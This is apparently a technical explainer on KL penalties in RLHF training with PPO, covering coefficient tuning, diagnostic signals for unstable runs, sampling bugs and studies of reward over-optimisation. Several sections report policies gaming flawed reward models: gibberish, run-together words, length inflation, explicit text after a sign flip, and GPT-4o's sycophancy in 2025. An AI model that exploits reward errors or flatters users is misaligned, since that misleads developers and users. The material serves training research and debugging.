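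Bai and colleagues also dealt with over-optimisation by other means. Some of their earlier policies answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help, which they attribute to optimising too hard for harmlessness. They then trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also collected new comparisons of their best policies' responses and used these to retrain the reward models. A team that can keep updating its reward model has more protection against over-optimisation than one with a fixed reward model, so it may manage with a weak KL penalty.

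Reward-model quality and run length therefore explain the disagreement better than score scale does, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this. To test it, an experiment would have to train the same policy at both coefficients, with a small and a large reward model, and continue well past the point where the weaker penalty seems harmless.

### Lost abilities and the choice of coefficient

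In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a stronger KL penalty would preserve what the model could do before RLHF. PPO had lowered the models' results on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests DROP and SQuADv2. Raising the KL coefficient significantly reduced the reward on validation prompts, and performance on the two tests never fully recovered. Measuring the KL from the original GPT-3 instead of the model that PPO started from gave similar results.

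Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better. One setting of the mix reversed the drops on both tests with minimal loss of reward, although the released recipe still trailed GPT-3 on both tests and on translation. Mixing probably worked better because pretraining text covers a much wider range of language, while the KL penalty acts only on responses to the training prompts and doesn't directly constrain how the model answers benchmark questions.

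Keeping the KL low should still limit forgetting somewhat. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, correlated strongly with the loss of older abilities ($R^2 = 0.96$). However, the InstructGPT test shows that a stronger penalty can lower reward too much before it restores the lost abilities.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a wide range of KL coefficients for their main task. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, though these numbers apply to their own reward model.

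The best value also depends on the reward model. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, it dropped from 0.05 to 0.0325 with a larger reward model. The larger model also tolerated low coefficients much better, which would make tuning easier.

In the same runs, the best value of $\beta$ depended on the benchmark. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, was highest at the lowest coefficient, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell considerably. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so policies that followed them more closely scored better with GPT-4 as the judge. A developer who tuned $\beta$ on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen the weakest penalty and missed the drop in mathematical accuracy.

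### Why fixed coefficients became usual

Ivison and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most recent implementations had moved away from the adaptive controller, citing InstructGPT and Llama 2 as examples. Only one of the four other codebases they compared still included it. They used a fixed coefficient themselves.

They don't explain the change, but there are several practical reasons for it. A fixed $\beta$ keeps the objective constant, so the critic doesn't have to adjust to a changing penalty coefficient. It also leaves one setting to tune instead of a starting value, a target and a horizon. A sensible KL target is hard to choose in advance for chat responses, because their lengths vary far more than those of 24-token continuations. The controller was mainly useful for making research runs comparable, which matters less to someone who only wants one good model.

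Fixed KL coefficients vary widely between projects. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a constant coefficient of 0.001, for about 420 updates of 256 responses each. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* used 0.2 with REINFORCE and a learned baseline, for 20,000 steps. These values differ 200-fold, but both can be reasonable because the scores, algorithms and lengths of training also differ. Copying a coefficient from another project is therefore risky.

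Controllers still appear in research. *GAC* (2026), which mixes supervised and reinforcement learning, includes one with a KL target of 0.02. The controller smooths the measured KL with a moving average, so one unusual batch has little influence, and it uses separate step sizes for upward and downward adjustments.

### Training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends only on the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a Bayesian reading of the objective, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. A smaller coefficient gives the evidence more weight, and at zero that weight becomes infinite. With a learned reward model, the optimal policy then puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest, however strange it is.

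Without a KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model produced gibberish. It began its continuations of three unrelated passages with the same words, and the reward classifier gave such text a mean score of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97 per cent probability that it was positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus produced different gibberish with an equally high score, so randomness alone did not keep the policy near sensible language. Zheng and colleagues got stable runs with an entropy bonus, but a 10 per cent change in its clipping threshold made training fail, so they recommend the KL penalty instead.

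Tasks with checkable answers are different because the reward has a ceiling. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps the reference model's correct solutions in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

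The smallest KL divergence from the reference model at which a policy always succeeds is 1.6 nats if the reference model succeeds one time in five, and 4.6 nats if it succeeds one time in a hundred. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is less than 0.005 even on the harder problem, where the reward rises by 0.99. Removing such a small penalty should hardly matter. Once every solution is correct, moving further from the reference model earns no more reward, whereas a learned reward model may keep giving higher scores to stranger text.

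*Echo Chamber* (2025) supports this for small models. In its PPO runs on mathematics with 150-million-parameter models, a coefficient of 0 performed much like the default of 0.001. In both cases the model came to write nearly all its solutions in one format, the program code of the TinyGSM dataset. A high coefficient prevented this. Correct answers earn the same reward in any format, so even a modest penalty can preserve a variety of formats.

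Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because the system no longer stores the reference model or runs it on every response. Even without the penalty, the policy may not drift as far as the objective would allow. Lambert explains that on-policy training reinforces responses the model already produces, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the starting model.

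The penalty can still help when a program can check the answer. In Yao and colleagues' mathematics runs, the largest model did much better with a well-placed penalty than with none, and Shah and colleagues' training on stale samples became unstable without one. The policy can also exploit a flawed checker, just as it can exploit a flawed reward model.

A compromise is to relax the penalty only where the model needs to explore. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic with numbers longer than those it had mastered, and multiplied each token's KL penalty by the model's certainty raised to a chosen power. With a power of 500, a token at 99.9 per cent certainty keeps 61 per cent of its penalty, while one at 99 per cent keeps less than 1 per cent. Powers from 10 to 500 slightly outperformed the ordinary penalty over nine random seeds, though the margins of error were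 wide. At 10,000, where even the 99.9 per cent token loses almost all of its penalty, performance dropped drastically, which suggests that the penalty on confident tokens was useful.

The KL penalty is still normal practice with learned reward models. Lambert describes KL from a reference model as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF implementations as of 2026, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a typical part of RLHF. If a run combines learned rewards with checkable ones, a coefficient low enough to be harmless on the checkable tasks may be too low for the rest. Using a separate coefficient for each type of prompt avoids this problem.

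## Diagnosing an unstable run

A sudden rise in KL can come from a low KL coefficient, an oversized update or a coding error, and each needs a different fix. Developers can tell them apart by logging several signals and checking for coding errors first, because these errors can make every other measurement misleading.

### What to log

The policy loss is a poor guide to whether a run is going well. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the loss may fluctuate while the model improves. Whitened advantages also average zero, so the loss starts near zero on every batch, regardless of response quality. The FAQ recommends watching the mean reward and the KL divergence first, but the mean reward can also rise in a failing run.

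| Signal | In a healthy run | What can hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Rises, then levels off | Normalising by batch keeps the average at zero |
| Spread and highest value of the raw scores | Fairly steady | Clipping cuts off the extreme scores |
| KL per response | Starts at zero, rises smoothly, levels off | An adaptive controller holds it near the target |
| KL per token | Follows the KL per response | Padding or longer responses dilute it |
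| Largest probability ratio | 1 before each batch's first gradient step, then moderate | The average ratio stays near 1 |
| Share of ratios clipped | Low and steady | It is always zero with one gradient step per batch |
| Critic error, relative to the variance of the returns | Falls, then stays low | The raw loss changes with the scale of the rewards |
| Response length | May shift early, then settles | A length limit |
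| Perplexity | May shift early, then settles | Entropy summed over a response grows with its length |

Scores normalised by batch look the same whether the raw score is rising or falling. An adaptive controller can similarly hide a change in the KL curve, because it adjusts the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to keep the KL near its target. If $\beta$ keeps climbing while the KL stays flat, the policy needs an increasingly strong penalty to stay near that target.

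Hugging Face advises that the average probability ratio should stay around 1 and that values such as 2 or 0.1 indicate drastic updates. Its PPO trainer logs the average and the variance, but not the largest value. In the earlier example of one extreme token among 25,000, the average hardly moves, but the variance rises from 0 to about 40.

The trainer also logs an entropy estimate summed over each response. If responses grow from 40 tokens at 1.5 nats each to 80 tokens at 0.8, the sum rises from 60 to 64, although the policy's token distributions have become much more concentrated. Perplexity, the exponential of the average entropy per token, falls from 4.5 to 2.2.

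Perplexity also helps to explain a rise in KL. On the same sampled tokens,

$$\text{KL per token} = \log \frac{\text{perplexity under the reference model}}{\text{perplexity under the policy}}.$$

If the policy and the reference model both start at a perplexity of 4 and the policy's falls to 2, the KL is 0.69 nats per token. It is also 0.69 if the policy's perplexity stays at 4 and the reference model's rises to 8. In the first case the policy has narrowed to a few ordinary phrasings, while in the second it is writing text that is unlikely under the reference model. The code already computes both sets of log-probabilities, so logging the two perplexities adds almost no computation.

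### What changed when training collapsed

The best evidence for these signals comes from Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO runs. The loss and the score looked healthy although the responses were no better, so the team compared the training of good and bad policies to find more useful signals.

When the reward model's score no longer matched human judgements, three measurements changed markedly: the KL divergence rose, responses became uniformly longer, and perplexity fell. This combination makes sense if the policy has found a few patterns that the reward model scores too highly. The policy would then repeat them with increasing probability, so its perplexity would fall as it moved away from the reference model.

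The long tail in the scores appeared only after the collapse. Zheng and colleagues argue that the best model comes from before that point, which is a good reason to save checkpoints often.

A change in length or perplexity alone is weak evidence of collapse. Both shifted similarly early in training in every variant that Zheng and colleagues tried, including the stable ones. They thought these shifts might reflect a bias in the reward model. They found it hard to rank two models of similar ability from curves of such metrics, though serious deviations were easy to spot. They give no thresholds, and they chose the signals after seeing which runs had failed, so a developer should compare each run with one known to be good.

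### The order of the checks

1. Before training, run the policy and the reference model with identical weights on the same responses. Apart from rounding, the KL should be zero at every token and every probability ratio should be 1.
2. Pass some obviously good and obviously bad responses through the whole reward calculation. The good ones should receive the higher final reward.
3. Read responses from the first batches, and keep reading them during the run, including those with the highest scores. Hugging Face points out that a faulty prompt or a response cut short is hard to see in the metrics but obvious in the text.
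4. Look at the ratios within one update. If they start at 1 and spread with every gradient step, the updates are too large.
5. Compare raw score, KL, length and perplexity across batches, and note which changed first.
6. Ask people or an independent model to judge responses from several checkpoints.

The second check also shows whether the code reads the score at the right token. In Hugging Face's summarisation models, only the output at the end-of-sequence token was a valid score, and the outputs at other tokens were almost always negative. One summary scored 0.65 at that token, but the output two tokens earlier was −1.83.

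Hugging Face's FAQ recommends starting from a working example, using a small model and changing one thing at a time. This is a good way to find coding errors, but some problems appear only in larger models. For example, PyTorch's Adam caused KL spikes in the largest GPT-2 but not in the smallest.

### Summaries without spaces

Two of the four runs of Hugging Face's 1-billion-parameter summarisation model ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both reached a higher training objective, the score minus the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

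In both runs, PPO increased its objective, the score minus the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the scores rose by more than that. Hugging Face advises users of its PPO trainer that this objective should keep rising if training works as intended, a test both runs would have passed.

The KL was a much clearer warning sign. Responses had at most 53 tokens, so the divergence was at least 0.9 nats per token in one run and 1.6 in the other. Checking the KL against the FAQ's recommended range of 0 to 10 would have flagged both runs. That range suits short responses, since the FAQ's example settings allow only 32 tokens. Response length was a less useful signal here because it was capped at 53 tokens.

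The missing spaces probably account for part of the KL. The model's vocabulary has separate tokens for a word with a space before it and the same word without one. In the middle of a sentence, the reference model assigns a much higher probability to the version with the space, so at least the first few run-together words would be very unlikely under that model.

The reward model is the obvious suspect. The table compares its accuracy on human preferences with how often it agreed with GPT-3.5:

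| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences (%) | Agreement with GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 63 | about 40 |
| 2.8 billion | 67 | 73 |
| 6.9 billion | 69 | 77 |

On accuracy, the usual test, the smallest model looked only slightly worse than the others, but it agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-3.5 also judged the final summaries, so this disagreement may have lowered the win rates, but text without spaces is a failure whichever model judges it.

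A weak reward model does not fully explain this, because only two of the four runs drifted this far. In a later test of Hugging Face's PPO trainer, a 1-billion-parameter model using a reward model from the same study won 64.7 per cent of comparisons after PPO, up from 33.0 per cent before. GPT-4o mini judged that test, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The first setting to change is the KL coefficient, $\beta$. If the score has risen by $S$ points at a divergence of $K$ nats, any $\beta$ above $S/K$ makes the over-optimised policy worse than the starting model under the training objective. For a hypothetical gain of 6 points at 85 nats, that threshold is about 0.07. $\beta$ may need to be well above the threshold, since a value only slightly higher could still allow milder over-optimisation.

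A run with several rewards needs a separate curve for each reward. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in comparison tests preferred the new model. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery.

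### KL that stays negative

An average KL that stays negative over many large batches usually means that the code sampled tokens from one distribution and computed their probabilities under another.

If $q$ is the distribution that actually produced the tokens, the average of the logged quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

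When the code samples from the policy, $q$ equals $\pi$ and the last term is zero. The average is negative only if the sampling distribution is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

*Sampling settings* are a common cause. Top-k sampling, for instance, draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens. Suppose the reference model gives these tokens a total probability of 0.95, while the policy gives them 0.60 in the same proportions. Every sampled token then has a log-ratio of −0.46, and a 53-token response has a measured KL of −24. With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL term adds 1.2 to the reward. The policy's remaining 40 per cent of probability is on tokens that the code never samples, so the reward model never scores them.

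A minimum length has a similar effect, because the code blocks the end-of-sequence token until the response is long enough. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the remaining tokens share 0.01 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference model. In the same proportions, each has a log-ratio of −4.5, so twenty such positions earn 4.5 points at $\beta = 0.05$. (The FAQ describes the policy giving the end-of-sequence token a very low probability, which would make the KL positive.)

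Hugging Face warns that exploiting such an error can be much easier for the policy than learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. It recommends sampling from the full distribution, without top-k, top-p or a minimum length.

*Mismatched log-probabilities* can make the KL negative before any training. If the code applies the temperature of 0.7 to the reference model but not to the policy, the average log-ratio in the earlier two-token example is −0.024 per token, or about −1.3 over 53 tokens.

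*Padding* can change a model's output if the code counts it when assigning token positions. The code has to exclude it both when generating text and when recomputing the probabilities. In Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's code, generation collapsed when the developers passed adjusted positions to a function that already made the adjustment. A developer can check for such errors by processing one response alone without padding and then again in a padded batch, which should give nearly identical results. Padding on the left instead of the right changed the average score of Hugging Face's largest reward model by only 0.0005.

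Comparing two identical models detects a temperature mismatch, but not top-k sampling or a minimum length, because both models assign the same probability to a given token however it was sampled. To find a sampling restriction, a developer has to compare the generator's sampling probability for each token with the probability the training code computes. Under top-k sampling, the generator's probability is higher because the generator rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

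The Hugging Face forum thread *Unstable PPO training* describes an extreme case in which a run logged a KL of −5,530 and an average probability ratio of about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$, then crashed on NaN values. For the average to be that high, at least one sampled token must have had a stored probability below $5 \times 10^{-16}$. A correct sampler would practically never choose such a token. The stored probabilities therefore almost certainly did not match the distribution that produced the text, and lowering the learning rate would not have fixed them.

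Hugging Face has suggested that PyTorch's more aggressive Adam updates may be another cause. These updates may make the KL penalty so large that training mainly reduces it, driving it below zero. This is unlikely to be the full explanation because, by the formula above, a strong penalty can push the average KL towards zero but not below it if the sampling and log-probabilities are correct. A strong penalty could still make an existing mismatch worse by increasing the reward for exploiting it.

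Clamping the KL at zero hides the error, and so does logging only the $k_3$ estimate, which is never negative. In the minimum-length example, the log-ratio is −4.5 but $k_3$ is 84.5. A developer who logs both will see them move in opposite directions, a strong sign of a sampling mismatch.

### A flipped sign

While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write positive continuations, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive, so the model quickly learned to produce only such text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem after training had finished.

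Reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish. Reversing the whole training objective, KL penalty included, would reward the policy for leaving the reference model:

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues report that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and that training still kept the model close to natural language. The likeliest reading is that the penalty's sign changed twice, once on its own and once with the total. It then worked as a penalty again, and only the score remained reversed. The ideal policy for that objective is

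$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The first factor explains the fluency, since responses that are very unlikely under the reference model remain unlikely unless their scores are extremely low. The second explains the content. At $\beta = 0.15$, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the one that scores a point lower becomes about 790 times as likely as the other. Because of the instruction to mark down explicit text, the reward model had learned to give it low scores, so reversing the sign made the policy more likely to produce it.

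If a bug flips the sign of the reward, KL and perplexity could both look normal, because the policy still writes ordinary sentences and stays close to the reference model. The raw score would fall if the code logged it before the sign change, but would appear to rise if the code logged it afterwards. Running known good and bad responses through the whole reward calculation would expose the error before training. Checking the reward model alone might miss it, because the bug could be in the code that uses the model's scores.

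Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller halt training, like the Andon cord that workers at Toyota can pull to stop a production line. An automatic stop based on KL would probably not have helped.

### From symptom to repair

The last column gives the first thing to change once the check has confirmed the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL is not zero before training | The code computes the two models' log-probabilities differently | Compare the models with identical weights | Use the same program, temperature and padding for both, and disable dropout |
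| Average KL stays negative | Restricted sampling or mismatched log-probabilities | Compare the generator's probabilities with the recomputed ones | Remove top-k, top-p and minimum length |
| Ratios start at 1, then spread widely | Updates are too large | Plot the largest ratio after each gradient step | Make fewer passes over each batch, then lower the learning rate |
| Score and KL rise while judged quality falls | Over-optimisation | Read the highest-scoring responses from several checkpoints | Return to an earlier checkpoint and raise $\beta$ |
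| Fluent text with the wrong content, at normal KL | Reversed sign or faulty reward model | Pass known good and bad responses through the whole reward calculation | Correct the code or the reward model, and leave the stabilising devices alone |
| KL climbs although $\beta$ is constant | The spread used to normalise the scores has shrunk | Plot $\beta$ times that spread | Normalise with fixed reference samples |
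| Critic error stays close to the variance of the returns | The critic has not learned, or the reward scale keeps changing | Plot the error and the variance together | Train the critic before the policy, and switch off reward whitening |
| Responses grow to the length limit | The policy has not learned to stop, or the reward model favours length | Count responses that end properly, and compare scores across lengths | Give padding its own token in supervised training, or penalise unfinished responses |
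| Normalised score is flat | Normalisation by batch | Plot the raw score | Change the log before changing the training |

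## Testing whether a device changed the final model

A device can smooth the training curves without improving the final model, so a developer has to compare finished models to find out whether it helped. The answer depends on what the comparison holds constant. In Hugging Face's study, for example, reward whitening shortened the summaries but hardly changed their quality at a given length.

### Moving along a trade-off or improving it

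*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. PPO then trained the policy on a proxy's score alone, and the gold score showed how much the policy had really improved.

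If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score in PPO runs followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $\log d$ reaches $a/b - 1$ and falls after that. The table gives two illustrative curves with $a = 1$.

| KL (nats) | Gold score, $b = 0.30$ | Gold score, $b = 0.27$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.59 | 2.83 |
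| 100 | 3.09 | 3.78 |
| 225 | 2.81 | 4.03 |
| 400 | 2.03 | 3.82 |

Suppose an untreated run follows the first curve and ends at 400 nats. A device that slows the policy, so that the run ends at 100 nats, raises the final gold score from 2.03 to 3.09. The developer could have got the same score by keeping an earlier checkpoint of the untreated run, because the device only moved the policy along the curve. A device that lowered $b$ to 0.27 would improve the trade-off, because the policy would score higher at every distance.

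Moving along the curve can still be useful because the developer doesn't have to find the best checkpoint, but it doesn't produce a model they couldn't have obtained otherwise.

### What a fair test holds constant

Testing a device takes several random seeds, because a run can fail by chance. Two of the four runs of Hugging Face's smallest summarisation model drifted into text without spaces. If half of all runs fail with or without the device, a test with one run on each side has a one-in-four chance that only the untreated run fails, which would make a useless device look effective. With four runs on each side, the chance that all the untreated runs fail and all the treated runs succeed is 1 in 256.

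The versions with and without the device need the same number of tuning attempts. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the best of 30 equally good models will beat the best of 3 by about 2.6 points on average through luck alone. Each version also needs its own sweep of the KL coefficient $\beta$, because score normalisation changes the effective strength of the penalty, and a comparison at a single $\beta$ may measure only that change.

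*Length and KL.* People and language models both tend to prefer longer answers, so a device that lengthens responses can win comparisons without improving them. Comparing models at equal KL is fair only when both come from the same optimiser. Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for 1,000 samples, and PPO needed far more KL for the same change in score. A policy can also change in ways that add KL without affecting the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score.

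If the judge shares the reward model's errors, it will give higher scores to a model that exploits them. Ivison and colleagues used reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences and extended one PPO run to three passes over the prompts. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, kept rising, while results on mathematics problems and on a test of following exact instructions rose and then fell.

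The test prompts should also be new to the policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits a policy's generalisation error into the parts caused by sampling a limited number of prompts and responses, by using the reward model on text unlike its training data, and by clipping the estimated KL. A device could reduce one part and increase another, and results on the training prompts would show only some of this.

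### Does a KL penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their runs. In a separate experiment they varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, which is why they compare the penalty to early stopping.

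The proxy score, however, was higher at a given KL in the runs with a penalty. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have concluded that the penalty improved the trade-off between quality and KL, when it had only widened the gap between the proxy score and real quality. Presumably the penalty pushed PPO towards ways of raising the proxy score that added less KL, including exploiting its errors.

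Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Ratio clipping also restrained the policy in every run, and they don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. The gold model is a reward model from the same family as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

This finding is compatible with that of Zheng and colleagues, who needed a penalty to keep long runs stable. They also thought the best model came from before the collapse, so stopping in time might have worked equally well. The penalty has the practical advantage that nobody has to monitor the run, although a developer still needs an independent judge to choose $\beta$.

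Larger proxy reward models did change the curve, lowering $b$ while leaving $a$ almost constant. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of training a new reward model between rounds. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$. With $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, four rounds would raise it from 3.09 to about 7.2. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

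### When a reward model makes extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can protect against a flawed reward model even in principle. They treated its score as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on how common very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

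Their proof builds a policy that exploits the error:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$.
2. Raise the total probability of responses whose error exceeds $t$ to $1/t$, and leave the proportions of all other responses unchanged.
3. The average error rises by about 1 or more, because a probability of $1/t$ multiplies an error of at least $t$.
4. If the original probability of exceeding $t$ was $p$, the KL cost is at most about $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{p}$.

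With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. Two example distributions show the difference:

| Threshold $t$ | KL cost if $p = 1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if $p = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy's score rises by a point or more for almost no KL, while its true quality hardly changes. Replacing the probability $1/t$ with $c/t$ makes the gain as large as desired, so no value of $\beta$ prevents the exploit. The formula for the ideal policy also fails, because its normalising constant $Z(x)$ becomes infinite. By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering $\beta$ raises the ideal policy's true quality, and does so without limit if true quality has no upper limit.

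Real reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings in 1 per cent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and raise the average score by about 0.026.

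Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation despite light tails, so light tails alone should not reassure a developer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is accurate on very good and very bad responses but makes large errors on ordinary ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then selects ordinary responses whose errors inflate their scores, and average quality falls back to where it started.

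In theory, reward clipping is preferable to a stricter KL penalty when extreme errors are possible, because a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. But clipping hides real differences if true rewards are also extreme. A trading agent with clipped profits, for example, receives the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit, however large. Kwa and colleagues think that holding KL at a target, as an adaptive controller does, would leave quality close to its starting level under heavy-tailed error, but they support this with a toy model, not a training run.

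These theorems describe which policies exist, but they don't show whether PPO will find them. PPO can reinforce only the responses it samples. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 10,000, the reference model produces a response above the threshold once in a trillion samples, and a typical run draws about a million.

### The ODIN sweeps

*ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, comes closest to a fair test of several devices at once. The researchers started from Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned chat model whose responses averaged 220 tokens. They trained a reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and ran PPO on 7,494 prompts from the same set.

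GPT-4 compared each trained model with Vicuna-7B on 300 open-ended prompts, judging every pair twice with the order reversed. The researchers summarised the results as

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}},$$

so 50 means no better than the starting model. They plotted the win score against average response length and compared the upper edges of the resulting clouds of points, which show the best win score found at each length. A useful device raises this edge.

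The sweep covered three learning rates and the settings below. A full grid would have 324 combinations, but the researchers did not finish all the runs with the smallest $\beta$. They evaluated three checkpoints from each run.

| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | Larger values curbed length but lowered the win score. With reward clipping, $\beta$ mattered little |
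| Ratio clip range $\epsilon$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Without reward clipping, smaller values raised the edge by about 2.5 points |
| Share of samples from an older policy | 0%, 50%, 87.5% | Larger shares led to longer responses and lower win scores near the starting length |
| Limit on the score | None, 4, 2 | A well-chosen limit raised the win score near the starting length |

Without reward clipping, a larger $\beta$ mostly moved the policy back towards Vicuna-7B, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Clipping probably weakens the effect of $\beta$ because it already caps what the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model, so the penalty has less exploitation to prevent. The clipping limit can be too tight. In runs with ReMax, an algorithm without a critic, a limit of 1 kept the policy from learning from good responses.

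The 2.5-point gain from a smaller clip range is less certain than it looks, because on 300 prompts it is a net difference of seven or eight wins. If 30 per cent of the comparisons are ties, the standard error of a single win score is about 4.8 points. The sweep reduces this uncertainty by covering many combinations, but results reach its upper edge through luck as well as quality. With reward clipping on, clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2, an odd pattern that could easily be noise.

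The researchers had expected older samples to reduce exploitation of the reward model, but they got the best results by updating the policy once on each fresh batch, where ratio clipping has no effect. Ivison and colleagues independently saw something similar when they generated 512 responses at a time instead of 64 and kept the updates the same size, so that later updates used older samples. Training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average over their benchmarks dropped from 61.7 to 61.1.

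Fixing the reward model worked better than tuning PPO. The researchers gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to track response length and the other to ignore it, and used only the second in PPO. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to almost zero, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best runs at a given length were better than those with the ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary model's runs used reward clipping, a length penalty and a larger search. Eight students compared models whose responses were similar in length, and they also preferred the one trained with the fixed reward model, by a margin that grew with length.

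The repair was incomplete. When people had preferred the shorter response, the new reward model scored it higher only 45 per cent of the time, up from 39 per cent.

### How much of the gain is length?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested several devices on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three sets of preferences: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). Each table cell gives the average length in tokens and then the win rate against standard PPO. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, judged 500 responses in each setting.

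| Treatment | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL coefficient, $\beta = 0.12$ | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |

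"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. Every other difference from standard PPO is statistically significant except the 49 and 48 per cent on WebGPT. There, reward scaling and omitting long outputs nearly halved the length with little loss in performance.

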